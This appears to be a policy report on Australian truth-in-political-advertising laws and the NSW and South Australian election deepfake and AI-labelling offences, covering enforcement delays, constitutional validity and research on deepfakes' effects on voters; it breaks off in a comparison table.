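The only complaint that succeeded in the ACT concerned a Labor advertisement that misquoted Leanne Castley, the deputy Liberal leader, on abortion. The commission received the complaint at 10.25 pm on 1 October 2024. The commissioner ruled against Labor on the evening of 17 October, and Labor published a retraction the next morning, one day before the election. Early voting had opened on 8 October, and the commission had expected about 60% of votes to be cast early. Many people had therefore voted before the retraction appeared.

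A member of the ACT Assembly later asked why the ruling had taken so long. The ACT Electoral Commission's *Answer to question taken on notice* set out the steps. Staff first found the advertisement and Castley's original statement, and looked for supporting documents. They wrote to Labor and waited for a reply, then wrote again to ask where the advertisement had run. Finally, they assessed whether it broke the law. The commission could not say how much time each step took, but said that being fair to the advertiser often means waiting more than 24 hours for an answer.

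A misquotation is among the easiest claims to check, so if this one took 16 days, a claim about hospital funding could easily take longer than the campaign. The staff could have saved some time by asking Labor in their first letter where the advertisement had run.

Independents for Canberra also criticised the speed of the process. Its campaign director, Leigh Cox, told Ng that the party complained about another Labor advertisement three and a half weeks before the election and got a decision one or two days before the vote. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and the party had no time to dispute the decision.

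The retraction also reached a different audience from the advertisement. Nick Tyrrell, the president of the Canberra Liberals, said the advertisement had run on prime-time television during the Australian Football League grand final, while the retraction appeared on social media. Similarly, people who read Labor's 2018 South Australian flyer in print would not necessarily have seen the party's post online.

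### Workload and tactical complaints

In 2022, 122 complaints were enough to cause trouble for South Australia's commission, although the totals alone make the prediction of a flood of complaints look exaggerated. Sherry said he had spent the vast majority of his time on truth-in-advertising matters, according to AAP's *Policing truth in campaign ads 'difficult'* (2022). InDaily's *'Stress, anxiety': SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022) quoted him as saying that his office had too few people to manage the complaints, which numbered up to 120 more than in 2018. That increase may include other kinds of complaint, because complaints about misleading advertisements rose by only 84.

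Supporters play down the staffing problem. The Australia Institute says that South Australia needs only about five people to handle all election complaints, a tiny fraction of the thousands who run an election. Most of those thousands are temporary polling staff who could not do this work, so a better comparison is with the 30 permanent staff reported in the Electoral Commission of South Australia's *2024-25 Annual Report*. Extra staff also cannot fully relieve the commissioner, who has to make the final decision on each advertisement while running the election.

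The ACT spent more on preparation. Its government gave the ACT Electoral Commission $301,000 for two temporary staff, and the commission borrowed an experienced official from South Australia, who worked remotely and part-time from July 2024. The $301,000 was about 4% of the election's cost, excluding public funding for parties and candidates. The commission considered the amount appropriate and asked the government to provide it at every election.

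NSW would need a larger team. At South Australia's 2022 rate, NSW would receive about 530 complaints if they rose in line with the number of voters, or about 240 if they rose in line with the number of lower house seats. A team that the government had funded and trained beforehand could handle either number, but a commissioner who had to decide every case personally in the last weeks of a campaign probably could not.

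The parties themselves create some of the South Australian workload. Sam Hooper, a lawyer and Liberal volunteer, told Ng that in 2018 and 2022 each party lodged multiple complaints to "bog the other side down". A former party official said both sides had strong legal teams and used the same tactics. David Gully, a former deputy commissioner, had seen no sign of this up to the 2010 election, which may explain why Mike Rann, who left office as premier in 2011, was unaware of it. The parties apparently took about 25 years to learn to use the law in this way, so good behaviour at the ACT's first election under its law is weak evidence of how parties there will behave at the fourth or fifth.

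Weatherill, by then working for McKinnon, repeated his concern about tactical complaints in December 2025 in evidence to the ACT Assembly's review of the 2024 election. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral* (2026) also records his view that truth laws restrain some of the worst lies.

### Trust in the commissions

The fear that enforcing a truth law would ruin a commission's reputation has little support in South Australia. Every South Australian Ng interviewed said people still regarded the commission as impartial, and the ACT interviewees said the same of theirs. Some interviewees had personal reasons to resent the law. In 2014, for example, the commission made Weatherill's party correct a Facebook post he had published as premier about free-range eggs.

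These were mostly politicians, party officials and the commissioners themselves, who are unlikely to be neutral about their own reputation. Ng did not survey voters. In the ACT commission's exit survey, 92% of voters were satisfied with their voting experience in 2024, but voters can be happy with the queues and staff without having a view on how the commissioner handles complaints.

Sherry told Ng that the law puts the commissioner in an uncomfortable position. Successful complainants have told the media that the independent umpire has found their opponent to be a liar. He still thinks the law works well and has improved how parties behave. His counterparts in NSW and Victoria, who do not want the job, expect greater damage than he has experienced, though their states have not had South Australia's four decades to get used to such a law. South Australia's record is good evidence that the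 main parties can continue to trust a commission that rules against them.

### Whether advertisements became more accurate

Browne's claim about party directors closely follows one of Ng's findings. The directors or secretaries of South Australia's parties check the wording of advertisements with lawyers and, when their party is in government, with the premier. One party told Ng it had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping printed material because of a single word or sentence, which suggests that parties take the law seriously.

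Ng also interviewed people in states without a truth law, which allows a rough comparison. Party officials there said they too try to be accurate, because being caught in a lie is embarrassing, but some check more carefully than others. They generally involve lawyers only when an advertisement attacks somebody or risks a defamation claim. South Australian parties therefore seem to check more of their material, plausibly because of the law.

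In the ACT, the parties said their advertisements were already accurate, so they had not changed their practices. ACT Labor's secretary, Ash van Dijk, said almost every advertisement carried quotes and sources. Labor also published the only advertisement the commissioner found misleading. The Greens MP Andrew Braddock thought the 2024 campaign was "a little bit more tempered" than earlier ones, at least in the parties' wilder claims. If the parties did not change their practices, the law may not be the reason for any such change in tone.

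A truth law does not necessarily make campaigns kinder. Gully described South Australia's 2022 election as probably the most spiteful he had seen in a long time, and Ng found that attack advertisements are as common and bitter there as elsewhere. The law allows unpleasant campaigning, so this does not count against it.

All the South Australian interviewees said the law had not discouraged honest speech. The pulped material raises some doubt about this, because the interviews do not show how many of the claims parties drop are false and how many are just hard to prove.

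#### Few prosecutions

Prosecutions are rare. South Australian courts have convicted both major parties, but Gully told Ng that a long gap in prosecutions after the late 1990s ended only in 2018, with a case against a local government candidate. In the ACT, the commission closed the one successful complaint once Labor had complied.

The small number of cases could mean that parties obey the law, or that they have little to fear from breaking it. Gully worried that without prosecutions, campaigners might see the commission as a "toothless tiger". Tyrrell said that when the only penalty is a retraction, the benefit of running a misleading advertisement may outweigh the risk. Van Dijk, from the other side of politics, thought a well-funded party could treat a fine of a few thousand dollars as a minor expense.

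Weatherill described a stronger deterrent. He said an adverse ruling would be a major news story and could lose a party a day of a four-week campaign. On this evidence, the law probably deters false claims better early in a campaign than in the last few days, when a party can expect the ruling to come too late to affect the campaign.

The number of complaints is also a poor measure of honesty. It can rise because parties lie more, because they make more tactical complaints, or because social media puts more advertisements in front of more people. Ng attributes the increase in 2022 to social media. If complaints did fall in 2026, advertisements may have been more honest, or people may have given up complaining.

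A better test would compare similar campaigns with and without the law. South Australia's law does not cover federal elections, where the same parties compete for the same voters. Researchers could collect advertisements from a state campaign and a federal one held around the same time, then have checkers judge the factual claims without knowing which campaign they came from. In the ACT, they could compare the 2020 election, held before the law took effect, with the 2024 election. No study has made this kind of comparison, so the evidence that the law makes advertising more accurate comes mainly from insiders' reports.

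### Proposals to improve the laws

South Australia's commission said in its report on the 2022 election, quoted by Ng, that the part of the Electoral Act that includes the truth offence was "showing its age" and could not deal properly with digital campaigning. It planned to review that part in 2024 and take proposals to parliament. Sherry already applies the offence to social media posts by parties, but platforms do not always cooperate when he cannot identify an author or the author refuses to remove a post.

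The ACT Electoral Commission had the more basic problem of deciding what counts as an advertisement. The territory's definition of "electoral advertisement" applies only to another part of the Act, so the commissioner had to use the Macquarie Dictionary's definition of "advertisement". The commission said it was still unclear whether the offence covers social media posts or recorded interviews, and asked the Assembly to add a definition. NSW could avoid this by defining the term from the start.

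Ng's 25 recommendations include giving the commissioner power to compel a retraction, which neither a definition nor more staff would provide. Ng would also require retractions to appear in the same place as the original, and at the same time of day if it was broadcast. Under that rule, Labor would have had to correct the Castley advertisement on prime-time television. Other recommendations include higher fines linked to party size, loss of public funding for breaches, and power to dismiss vexatious complaints. Linking fines to party size would address van Dijk's point without bankrupting an independent over one leaflet.

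Ng also wants clearer deadlines for decisions, and some interviewees suggested two or three days. The Castley case shows how hard it would be to meet such a deadline and still give the advertiser time to reply. Another suggestion was to release rulings in batches, perhaps halfway through the campaign and again at the end, so that complaints produce fewer news stories. This would make tactical complaints less rewarding, but it could also leave a false advertisement running for another week or two after the commissioner had decided.

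The Assembly committee that reviewed the 2024 election also heard from opponents. Matt Watts argued that truth laws create red tape for honest campaigners while those who mean to deceive ignore them. An example Van Dijk had given Ng partly supports Watts. During the campaign, somebody put anonymous letters in letterboxes claiming the government would knock down a whole suburb's houses and build apartments, and Labor could do nothing because nobody knew who had written them.

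In its final report of June 2026, the ACT Legislative Assembly committee did not recommend repealing the ACT's truth offence or adopt Ng's proposals for stronger penalties. It asked the government to consider the commission's outstanding recommendations further. It also proposed replacing the ACT's broad definition of "electoral matter" with the federal one, which covers only material whose dominant purpose is to influence how people vote. The truth offence applies only to advertisements containing electoral matter, so this change could exempt some advertisements that the commissioner can now examine.

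## Whether the laws are compatible with the Australian Constitution

A court can strike down a truth in political advertising law, or either of the NSW offences on AI material, if the provision restricts political communication more than the Constitution allows. Based on the cases decided so far, a NSW copy of the South Australian law would probably survive a challenge. The NSW deepfake offence is more vulnerable because it covers obvious jokes and accurate political points as well as deception.

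### The implied freedom and its test

Australia's Constitution does not mention freedom of speech, but it requires that the people directly choose the members of federal parliament. In 1992 the High Court reasoned that voters cannot make a real choice unless they can discuss politics freely. In *Australian Capital Television Pty Ltd v Commonwealth*, the court struck down a federal ban on political advertising on radio and television during election periods. The government said the ban would make parties less dependent on donors, but the scheme also gave most of the free airtime to parties already in parliament.

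The implied freedom of political communication binds state parliaments too, because people arguing about hospitals or schools can rarely separate state politics from federal politics. It limits what parliaments can do but does not give anyone a personal right to speak. A campaigner charged under an election law can therefore argue that the law is invalid. A television station does not breach the freedom by refusing an advertisement.

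In *Hopper v Victoria*, decided in April 2026, four of the seven High Court judges set out the test as three questions (McNamara 2026, *Money, It's a Hit*). The first is whether the law burdens political communication. Almost any restriction does, but the court also considers how heavy the burden is, because a heavier burden needs a better justification. The second is whether the law's purpose is compatible with representative and responsible government. Preventing corruption is compatible, but protecting ministers from criticism would not be.

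The third question, which decides most cases, is whether the law is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to its purpose. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), a majority of the High Court divided this question into three steps:

- **Suitable:** the law must have a rational connection to its purpose.
- **Necessary:** there must be no obvious and compelling alternative that would work as well and burden communication significantly less.
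- **Adequate in its balance:** the harm to political communication must not manifestly outweigh the law's benefit.

Judges now disagree about these steps. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 329* (2025) reports that in *Babet v Commonwealth*, a case about the registration of Clive Palmer's United Australia Party, four judges said courts do not have to apply them in every case. Justice Edelman applied them in *Babet* out of respect for precedent. A year later, in *Hopper*, he wrote that a test based on them "should now be treated as dead", though he wanted to keep the inquiry into necessity.

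The main rival method comes from Stephen Gageler, now Chief Justice. As the legal academic Pender (2022) explains in *Regulating Truth and Lies in Political Advertising*, Gageler first works out how serious the burden is and then decides how closely to examine the law. He has called for close scrutiny of restrictions on political communication in elections. The purpose must be compelling, and the law can go no further than is reasonably necessary to achieve it. A law could fail this test but pass the *McCloy* version, under which a narrower alternative counts against the law only if its burden is significantly lighter.

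LSJ, a legal journal, said it was unclear whether Gageler's method would replace the *McCloy* steps. Under either method, NSW would have to explain why Parliament did not choose a narrower rule.

### How NSW laws have fared

NSW has had mixed results defending its election laws. In *Unions NSW v New South Wales* (2013), the High Court struck down a rule that parties could accept donations only from individuals on the electoral roll, which excluded unions, companies and residents who could not vote. The state said it was trying to prevent corruption. According to Roth and Gotsis's summary of the decision, the ban was too broad and had no obvious connection to possible corruption.

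The state won in *McCloy*, which upheld its caps on donations and its ban on donations from property developers. It lost again in 2019, after Parliament more than halved the campaign spending limit for unions and other outside groups, to $500,000. NSW had not shown why it needed the lower limit.

Victoria suffered a heavier defeat in *Hopper & Anor v State of Victoria* (2026). The state had capped donations at about $5,000 per donor over four years, but exempted money that parties received from their own "nominated entities". Only the Labor, Liberal and National parties had appointed entities before the deadline to qualify under looser rules, and the Liberals' entity held almost $90 million. Two independent candidates challenged the scheme. Victoria conceded that it could not justify the deadline, and the High Court of Australia unanimously held the whole part of the Act invalid because it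 could not remove the defective rules and leave a workable law.

The next day, 16 April 2026, the NSW Court of Appeal ruled against a state ban on protest marches, as reported in NSW Courts' *NSW Government's Blanket Ban on Protest Marches is Unconstitutional, Court Finds*. The judges said a law restricting political communication must pursue a legitimate purpose by means "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to it. The AI offences had taken effect nine days before the ruling.

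However, courts do not strike down every law that restricts politics. In 2025, the High Court decided three major challenges based on the implied freedom and unanimously rejected all three. In the NSW donation and spending cases, the state had difficulty justifying its methods. A truth law or a deepfake ban would face the same problem, because protecting voters from deception is a legitimate purpose but does not justify every restriction.

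### A truth in political advertising law

The only direct ruling on a current Australian truth law is *Cameron v Becker* (1995), the case about Labor's false advertisement on school closures. The Full Court of South Australia's Supreme Court rejected Labor's argument that section 113 breached the implied freedom. Justice Lander said voters had an interest in not being deceived, and the law went no further than necessary to protect that interest. Justice Olsson called the law "manifestly proportionate".

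The ruling helps supporters of a NSW law but does not settle whether such a law would be constitutional. A state court cannot bind the High Court, and the judges decided *Cameron* two years before the High Court set out the basis of the present test in *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation*. Justice Lander treated section 113 as a rule about how people communicate, which he thought needed less scrutiny than a rule about what they say. Pender doubts that classification, and he seems right, because applying section 113 requires examining what an advertisement says.

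Pender therefore applied the modern test to the South Australian and ACT laws. The first issue was whether lies count as political communication. In a 2021 case about foreign interference, the federal government argued that the freedom does not protect communication that undermines voters' free and informed choice, but the High Court decided the case on other grounds. The court had earlier held that the freedom can cover insulting language. Pender expected a court to accept that a truth law burdens political communication, both because of that ruling and because such a law may also discourage people from making honest claims.

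The laws place a modest burden on the implied freedom of political communication because they cover only factual claims in advertisements. A candidate can still repeat a false claim in an ordinary radio interview. The laws' purpose is also easy to defend. In 1912, long before the High Court recognised the implied freedom, Justice Isaacs wrote that parliament could guard against "fraudulent misrepresentation" in elections.

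At the necessity stage, an opponent could propose three narrower laws: one that bans only plainly false statements, one that applies only in the last weeks of a campaign, or one that covers only parties and candidates. Pender thought the first would make little difference to the burden and the other two might work less well. If the ban covered only parties and candidates, for example, a party could have a friendly outside group publish the claims it could not make itself. He concluded that both existing laws would probably survive, even under Gageler's stricter method.

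This conclusion is persuasive, although the evidence that truth laws improve advertising comes mainly from party insiders. Under the *McCloy* test, a law is suitable if it is capable of achieving its purpose, so NSW would not need to prove that a law had already made campaigns more honest. The threat of a public retraction is plainly capable of discouraging false claims. The lack of measured results would matter more if NSW wanted heavy penalties or a much wider ban.

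#### Changes that would add risk

Some proposals to strengthen truth laws would also make them easier to challenge. In *Are Truth in Political Advertising Laws Constitutional?*, Pender (2022) warned against giving an electoral commission the final say on whether a claim is accurate. Limiting appeals would increase the burden on political communication. If NSW let a commissioner (as Ng has proposed) or a panel order retractions, it should therefore let advertisers take the dispute to court quickly.

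Letting rival candidates enforce the law themselves could save the commission work, but they might bring weak cases to make their opponents spend money on lawyers. Pender thought the existing laws were easier to defend because only the electoral commissioners could seek orders against advertisers. But the wording of the ACT's general injunction power suggests that candidates can use it too. If they can, the ACT law is slightly easier to challenge than he assumed.

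Extending a law to exaggeration, half-truths or opinion would be even riskier. The petitioners' demand for "the same standard" as business would require this if taken literally. Donald Page's 2007 bill, which was limited to factual claims and relied on fines, would have been much safer.

Like Ng, Pender suggested linking fines to a party's size. He proposed capping them at a percentage of the party's annual income. This would formally treat parties differently, but with a better reason than Victoria had for favouring parties that already had large reserves.

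### The NSW deepfake offence

Most of the parliamentary debate about the AI offences in March 2026 concerned the implied freedom, according to Roth and Gotsis. For the opposition, Alister Henskens argued that the offences would breach it, and moved amendments to add a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. Jenny Aitchison rejected the amendments for the government, saying the bill was already targeted enough to avoid a "chilling effect on lawful political communication". NSW Parliament also lists an opposition amendment in the Legislative Council, which passed the bill unchanged.

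Defamation law has similar defences. A person who publishes a damaging claim can defend it by showing that it is substantially true, or that it is a comment based on true facts. But section 189A covers only depictions of acts that the real person never performed. The depiction itself therefore cannot be true, so the opposition's defence would have to protect the political message behind it.

This defence would help someone who made an AI video of a minister padlocking a hospital that she had in fact decided to close, because the video's message was substantially true. It might also protect a realistic fake recording of the minister admitting to the closure in a private meeting. Voters would learn the truth about the closure but be deceived about the admission, and a court would have to investigate the minister's plans. Henskens had found a weakness in the offence, but his solution could have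 protected some of the deepfakes that most need to be banned.

The parliamentary committee that checks bills for their effect on personal rights did not raise the issue. NSW Parliament's *Legislation Review Digest No. 43 of 58* (2026) commented on the removal of a defence to the offence of failing to vote, which carries a maximum fine of $110. It listed the AI offences, which carry up to six months in prison, but did not comment on them. The committee's silence gives the government little help, because the committee did not analyse the implied freedom and cannot decide whether a law is valid.

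#### Narrower alternatives

A court would readily accept the government's purpose of protecting voters from AI misinformation. Banning a convincing fake confession two days before an election is a rational way to pursue that purpose, but the connection is much weaker for the obvious joke about Helen Marsh and the giant teapot. The government could argue that people may edit a joke into something more convincing, or that a simple ban is easier to enforce in a short campaign. A court might accept this, but it would also consider whether a narrower law could achieve the same purpose.

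One option is the offence Andrew Ray proposed in 2021, which would cover only altered images with materially inaccurate or misleading statements on electoral matters. Roth and Gotsis report that Ray thought the implied freedom might protect even false speech, so any deepfake law would need to be suitable, necessary and adequate in its balance. His proposed defence for labelled satire, which would also cover education and comedy, could make the teapot video lawful.

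Ray's offence is narrower in some respects but not all. A statement need only be inaccurate or misleading, whereas South Australia requires both, so the offence could cover an altered image with an accurate but misleading caption. It would also be harder to apply, so the government could argue that it is less practical than section 189A.

That answer would not work against a simpler alternative. Parliament could have limited section 189A to depictions of acts that a reasonable person would think had really happened, which is the test it used for the labelling offence in the next section. The teapot would then be legal, the fake confession would remain illegal, and nobody would have to rule on hospital policy. The government would need a good reason for using this test in one offence but not the other.

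The prison term is also hard to justify. In *Evans v Crichton-Browne*, the High Court read the federal ban on misleading voters narrowly, partly because offenders could go to prison. Pender expected a truth law with a prison term to face closer scrutiny, and thought a government would probably have to show that fines did not work. NSW adopted prison terms without first trying fines alone. South Australia's deepfake offence, otherwise similar to section 189A, has a maximum fine of $5,000 for an individual and no prison term.

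#### A short ban that ignores truth

Section 189A has some constitutional advantages over a truth law. Officials do not have to rule on whether a party's claims are accurate. The section also restricts how a message is presented more than what it says, since Marsh's rival can still make the same accusation in a speech or a leaflet.

The short period lightens the burden, but the restriction applies in the weeks when political communication matters most. A restriction can be invalid even if it is limited to election periods, as was the broadcasting ban that the High Court struck down in 1992. That ban was much more severe, since it closed radio and television to ordinary political advertising and favoured established parties.

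Overall, section 189A is harder to defend than a carefully drafted ban on false statements of fact. A truth law can apply all year and cover many more subjects, but it restricts only claims that are both inaccurate and misleading, so it stays close to its purpose of protecting voters from deception. Section 189A also restricts some material that deceives nobody. Limiting the ban to about 20 days reduces how much harmless material it affects, but is not a reason to ban that material at all.

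A court might not strike down the whole offence. NSW law requires judges to interpret an Act, where they can, so that it stays within Parliament's power. They might decide that a video "purports to be" a depiction of a real person only if it presents itself as a genuine recording. This would save the ban on deceptive deepfakes and exclude the teapot. That reading may stretch the wording, though, because the definition's other test already covers convincing likenesses. *Hopper* also shows that the High Court will not repair a law if that means rewriting it.

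The labelling offence would be easier to defend than the deepfake ban if challenged separately, because campaigners can still publish realistic AI material with a statement about its origin. Australian election law has long required similar disclosures. In *Smith v Oldham* (1912), the High Court upheld a federal rule that published election commentary must carry its author's name and address, but that was 80 years before it recognised the implied freedom. The labelling offence's main weakness is its prison term. The offence, in section 189B, also relies on a definition in section 189A, so a court that struck down the deepfake ban would need to leave that definition in place.

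### Why American cases are a poor guide

In August 2025, a US federal judge struck down a California law against materially deceptive election material, including deepfakes, holding that it breached the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The challengers included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice. The judge also blocked a related law requiring large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes, but did so because it conflicted with a federal law protecting internet companies.

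Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to influence an election. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that the other challenger, a state legislator, had waited too long to seek an urgent order. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

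These cases are a weak guide to how an Australian court would rule. The First Amendment protects speech expressly, and American judges usually apply their strictest test, which few laws pass, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Australian judges give parliaments more room to choose between reasonable restrictions. For example, Washington State's highest court struck down a truth in political advertising law in 2007, while South Australia's has survived since 1985.

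The California law let people publish parodies if they added a disclosure in large enough text, but the judge found that the required text would have filled the entire screen in Kohls's video. If the NSW government prescribes a minimum size for section 189B's written statement, it will need to leave room for the message itself.

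## Whether AI-generated advertisements need a rule of their own

The case for a separate offence depends partly on whether deepfakes harm voters and candidates in ways that a leaflet containing false claims cannot. If they do, Parliament has a good reason to treat them differently. If the harm is about the same, a general ban on false statements of fact would deal with most of it, and a separate offence would mainly add restrictions on jokes.

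### What political deepfakes do

Walker and colleagues wrote the American study, *Beyond deception* (2025), which found that most of its 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election were not trying to fool anyone. They also sorted the deepfakes by whether they flattered or attacked the politician. Roth and Gotsis give the results:

| | Flattering | Hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially deceptive | 10.1% | 11.6% | 21.7% |
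| Not intended to deceive | 43.5% | 34.8% | 78.3% |

The largest group flattered politicians by showing them in obviously fictional scenes, for example as superheroes. Only about eight of the 70 were realistic fakes that made an opponent look bad, the kind legislators usually have in mind.

The sample came from a database of deepfakes that its compilers consider socially or politically significant, so it reflects what attracted attention more than what voters typically saw. A deepfake also counted as non-deceptive if its maker clearly marked it as AI-generated. Some of the 78.3% may therefore be realistic videos that would have deceived people without a label.

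*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (Hameleers et al., 2024) found that deepfakes could damage a politician's reputation without being particularly credible. Those that strayed furthest from the politician's known positions did more damage than the plausible ones. A law that covers only convincing fakes would miss some of this harm. But cartoonists have always damaged politicians' reputations with scenes that nobody believed, and that harm does not justify banning cartoons.

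Viorela Dan's *Deepfakes as a democratic threat* (2025) tested deepfake videos that implicated innocent politicians in scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. These videos are closer to the fake confession that worries politicians in NSW. According to Roth and Gotsis, the videos caused "substantial reputational damage", but journalists' fact checks could greatly reduce or eliminate it.

Dan's result is encouraging, but an experimenter can make sure that people who see the fake also see the fact check, and a campaign cannot. The Canberra Liberals raised this problem when Labor corrected a television advertisement on social media. The result supports a rule that gets corrections published quickly and prominently, but neither of the NSW offences provides for corrections.

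The more useful comparison for legislators is between a deepfake and the same lie in another form. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports a 2020 experiment in which Americans watched a deepfake video of an invented political scandal, heard it as audio or read it as text. Many people believed the video, but it was no more convincing than the other versions. AI video has improved enormously since 2020, so a new test might find a difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that voters believe whatever they see on video and distrust what they read.

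#### Effects on votes

No study has shown that a deepfake decided an election. Roth and Gotsis report that the Australian Electoral Commission has found no evidence that AI decided any result. Łabuz and Nehring reached a similar conclusion in *On the way to deepfake democracy?* (2024), which examined deepfakes from 11 countries that held elections or had campaigns under way in 2023. They added that this "does not mean no effect at all", and saw signs that people were losing trust in information, politics and the media.

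Deciding an election is a very demanding test, and few misleading leaflets would pass it either. Andrew Ray, the legal scholar who proposed a narrower deepfake offence, pointed out that changing as few as 100 votes could matter in a marginal seat. No opinion poll could detect a change that small among the tens of thousands of voters in a NSW electorate, let alone trace it to one video.

The 2023 elections are also becoming a poor guide, because some parties now use AI throughout their campaigns. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes the extensive use of AI-generated content by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, as a turning point in campaign strategy.

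During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, deepfake news reports showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. They also claimed that the election was cancelled and that another candidate had won by default. Connolly publicly denied the story and complained to the platforms and the electoral commission, and some platforms removed the videos. She won, but nobody knows how many votes the videos lost her or whether the publicity gained her some.

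A campaign that published those videos in NSW during the regulated period would commit the deepfake offence. It might also break section 183, the older rule against misleading people about casting their votes, because somebody who thinks the election is cancelled may not vote. The worst deepfakes may therefore be illegal even without a special rule. Deepfakes that mislead voters about a politician's character or policies are the harder cases.

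### What labels do

Labelling restricts speech less than a ban and is popular. In a March 2025 survey of 1,010 Australians by Adobe, a software company that promotes its own labelling technology, 78% supported stricter rules requiring clear labels on AI-generated political content. But recent experiments give less reason to expect that labels will change what people think.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups. This need not be irrational, since a good argument is still good if an AI wrote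 it.

A fake recording is different because it persuades people by appearing to show that something happened. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether warnings remove this influence in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after being warned that the video was fake. Even people who believed the warning often relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty.

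Neither experiment used Australian election advertisements, and both gave participants a chance to read the label, which somebody scrolling on a phone may never notice. On this evidence, a label is a weak remedy for a realistic fake confession, which is an argument for banning such videos outright.

A label can also get lost when an advertisement is shared. In July 2024, Queensland's Liberal National Party posted a deepfake on TikTok of the Labor premier, Steven Miles, dancing. Federal Labor had released a similar parody of Peter Dutton the month before. UTS's *dirty dancing* (2024) notes that both parties disclosed the use of AI in the post but not in the video. Anyone who downloaded either video and shared it elsewhere would have left the disclosure behind. The NSW and South Australian rules avoid this problem by requiring the statement to be part of the advertisement.

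South Australia is stricter about how the label must look and sound. Section 115C of its Electoral Act requires a video to carry legible text throughout and a clearly audible statement of at least three seconds at the beginning or end. Both must be in the same language as the rest of the advertisement. NSW leaves such details to regulations.

### South Australia's ban

South Australia's deepfake ban, section 115B, came into effect before the March 2026 state election, as the South Australian Attorney-General's Department (2025) announced in October 2025. It prohibits distributing an AI-generated electoral advertisement that shows a real person doing something they did not do, unless that person has consented in writing. NSW borrowed much of the wording five months later but changed several important details.

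South Australia's ban covers material "generated wholly by artificial intelligence", or created or altered with technology that the regulations prescribe. If a party films an actor and uses AI only to replace the face, AI has not generated the whole video, so the ban applies only if the regulations prescribe that technology. The NSW offence would apply without a regulation, because it covers material that AI has significantly altered.

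In other ways, the South Australian law is broader. It has no equivalent of the regulated period, so it can apply to an electoral advertisement months before the writ. It also has no exception for cartoons, so an AI-drawn caricature with the premier's name underneath "purports to be" a depiction of the premier and would seem to need his written consent. The state's labelling rule has no test of realism either, so an advertisement showing a dragon needs a label if AI made the whole advertisement.

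The department describes the laws as a ban on AI advertisements "designed to mislead voters", but, as with the NSW offence, a prosecutor does not have to prove that an advertisement was designed to mislead.

South Australia's parliament copied the enforcement procedure for its deepfake rules from its truth in political advertising law, including the high standard of proof that makes the procedure hard to use late in a campaign. According to ECSA, the maximum fine for a corporate body is $10,000 for a deepfake and $25,000 for a misleading factual claim, so legislators evidently did not regard deepfakes as the more serious offence.

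#### What the ban adds to a truth law

Section 113, South Australia's truth in political advertising law, already covered some deepfakes. In *Cameron v Becker*, Labor broke the section by misreporting what a Liberal spokesman had said about school closures. An AI video of the spokesman announcing the closures would make the same false claim more vividly, and a court would have good reason to treat it the same way.

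Section 115B makes a case against a deceptive deepfake easier to prove, because the commissioner does not have to show that the video is misleading to a material extent. It also covers deepfakes that make no factual claim, such as one of a politician dancing. In a state that already has a truth law, a deepfake ban therefore allows quicker decisions about deceptive videos but also prohibits a good deal of satire.

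#### The March 2026 election

The March election was the first general election under the ban. The Electoral Commission of South Australia's *ECSA Candidate Briefings* (2026) reminded candidates that complainants had to supply their own proof. The victim of a deepfake can easily deny doing what the video shows, but it is much harder to prove, without the original files, that AI generated the whole video.

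In the final week, The Point found accusations of lying "muted" and partly credited the truth law. This does not show whether section 115B also had an effect, since parties may have avoided deepfakes because of the ban or because they expected voters to dislike them. Without an official count of complaints under the new sections, the election is not evidence for or against Jenny Aitchison's reliance on the South Australian model.

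### Five Australian cases

Parties in places without a deepfake ban have used AI more freely. In October 2024, the Canberra Liberals ran Australia's first political advertisement made completely with AI, according to *Liberal Party runs first fully AI-generated political ad in Australia* (Croft, 2024). It featured Bob, a man who votes for the same party at every election. The narrator complained of "20 years of broken promises" and told the Labor chief minister, Andrew Barr, "we're not happy, Andrew". An AI depiction of Barr appeared beside news headlines about hospital waiting times and housing.

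The ACT already had a law on truth in political advertising by then, but no rule on AI. Its electoral commission later said it would have had no recourse if anyone had raised concerns about AI during the campaign (Fenwicke, 2025, *ACT Government not ready to update laws to tackle AI deepfakes*). The commission could still have acted on a false claim in an AI advertisement, but it had no power to object to the use of AI itself.

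Three more examples come from Victoria's 2026 election campaign, including the Liberals' deepfakes about Premier Ben Carroll's naps. Labor published a Halloween advertisement featuring Liberal leader Jess Wilson and One Nation's Warren Pickering. According to The Point, it showed them supposedly threatening to "Americanise" Australian health care.

One Nation launched its campaign in Melbourne in early October with an AI-generated video montage. Dib (2026), who attended the launch, writes in *Inside One Nation's Extreme, AI-Fuelled Campaign Launch* that the montage focused on various racial minorities. The Point quotes a description of it as a "collection of racist tropes".

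The Tasmanian example began when the Liberal premier, Jeremy Rockliff, claimed that a public school was removing "all references to Christmas" from its end-of-year celebrations, which The Point calls erroneous. Eric Abetz, a minister in Rockliff's government, followed the claim with the AI-generated picture of the sad child and the cancelled nativity play. When critics said the scenario was invented, Abetz posted a deepfake of himself playing basketball.

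The table assumes each item is electoral material published in NSW during the regulated period, without the consent of anyone depicted. It applies South Australia's truth law and the two NSW offences. The results are predictions, and small details of wording or appearance could change several of them.

| Advertisement | Truth law | Deepfake ban | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra Liberals on Andrew Barr | Probably no breach. "Broken promises" is an opinion, and the headlines are a breach only if false | Probably a breach, if AI shows Barr doing anything he did not do | Label needed if Barr or Bob looks real |
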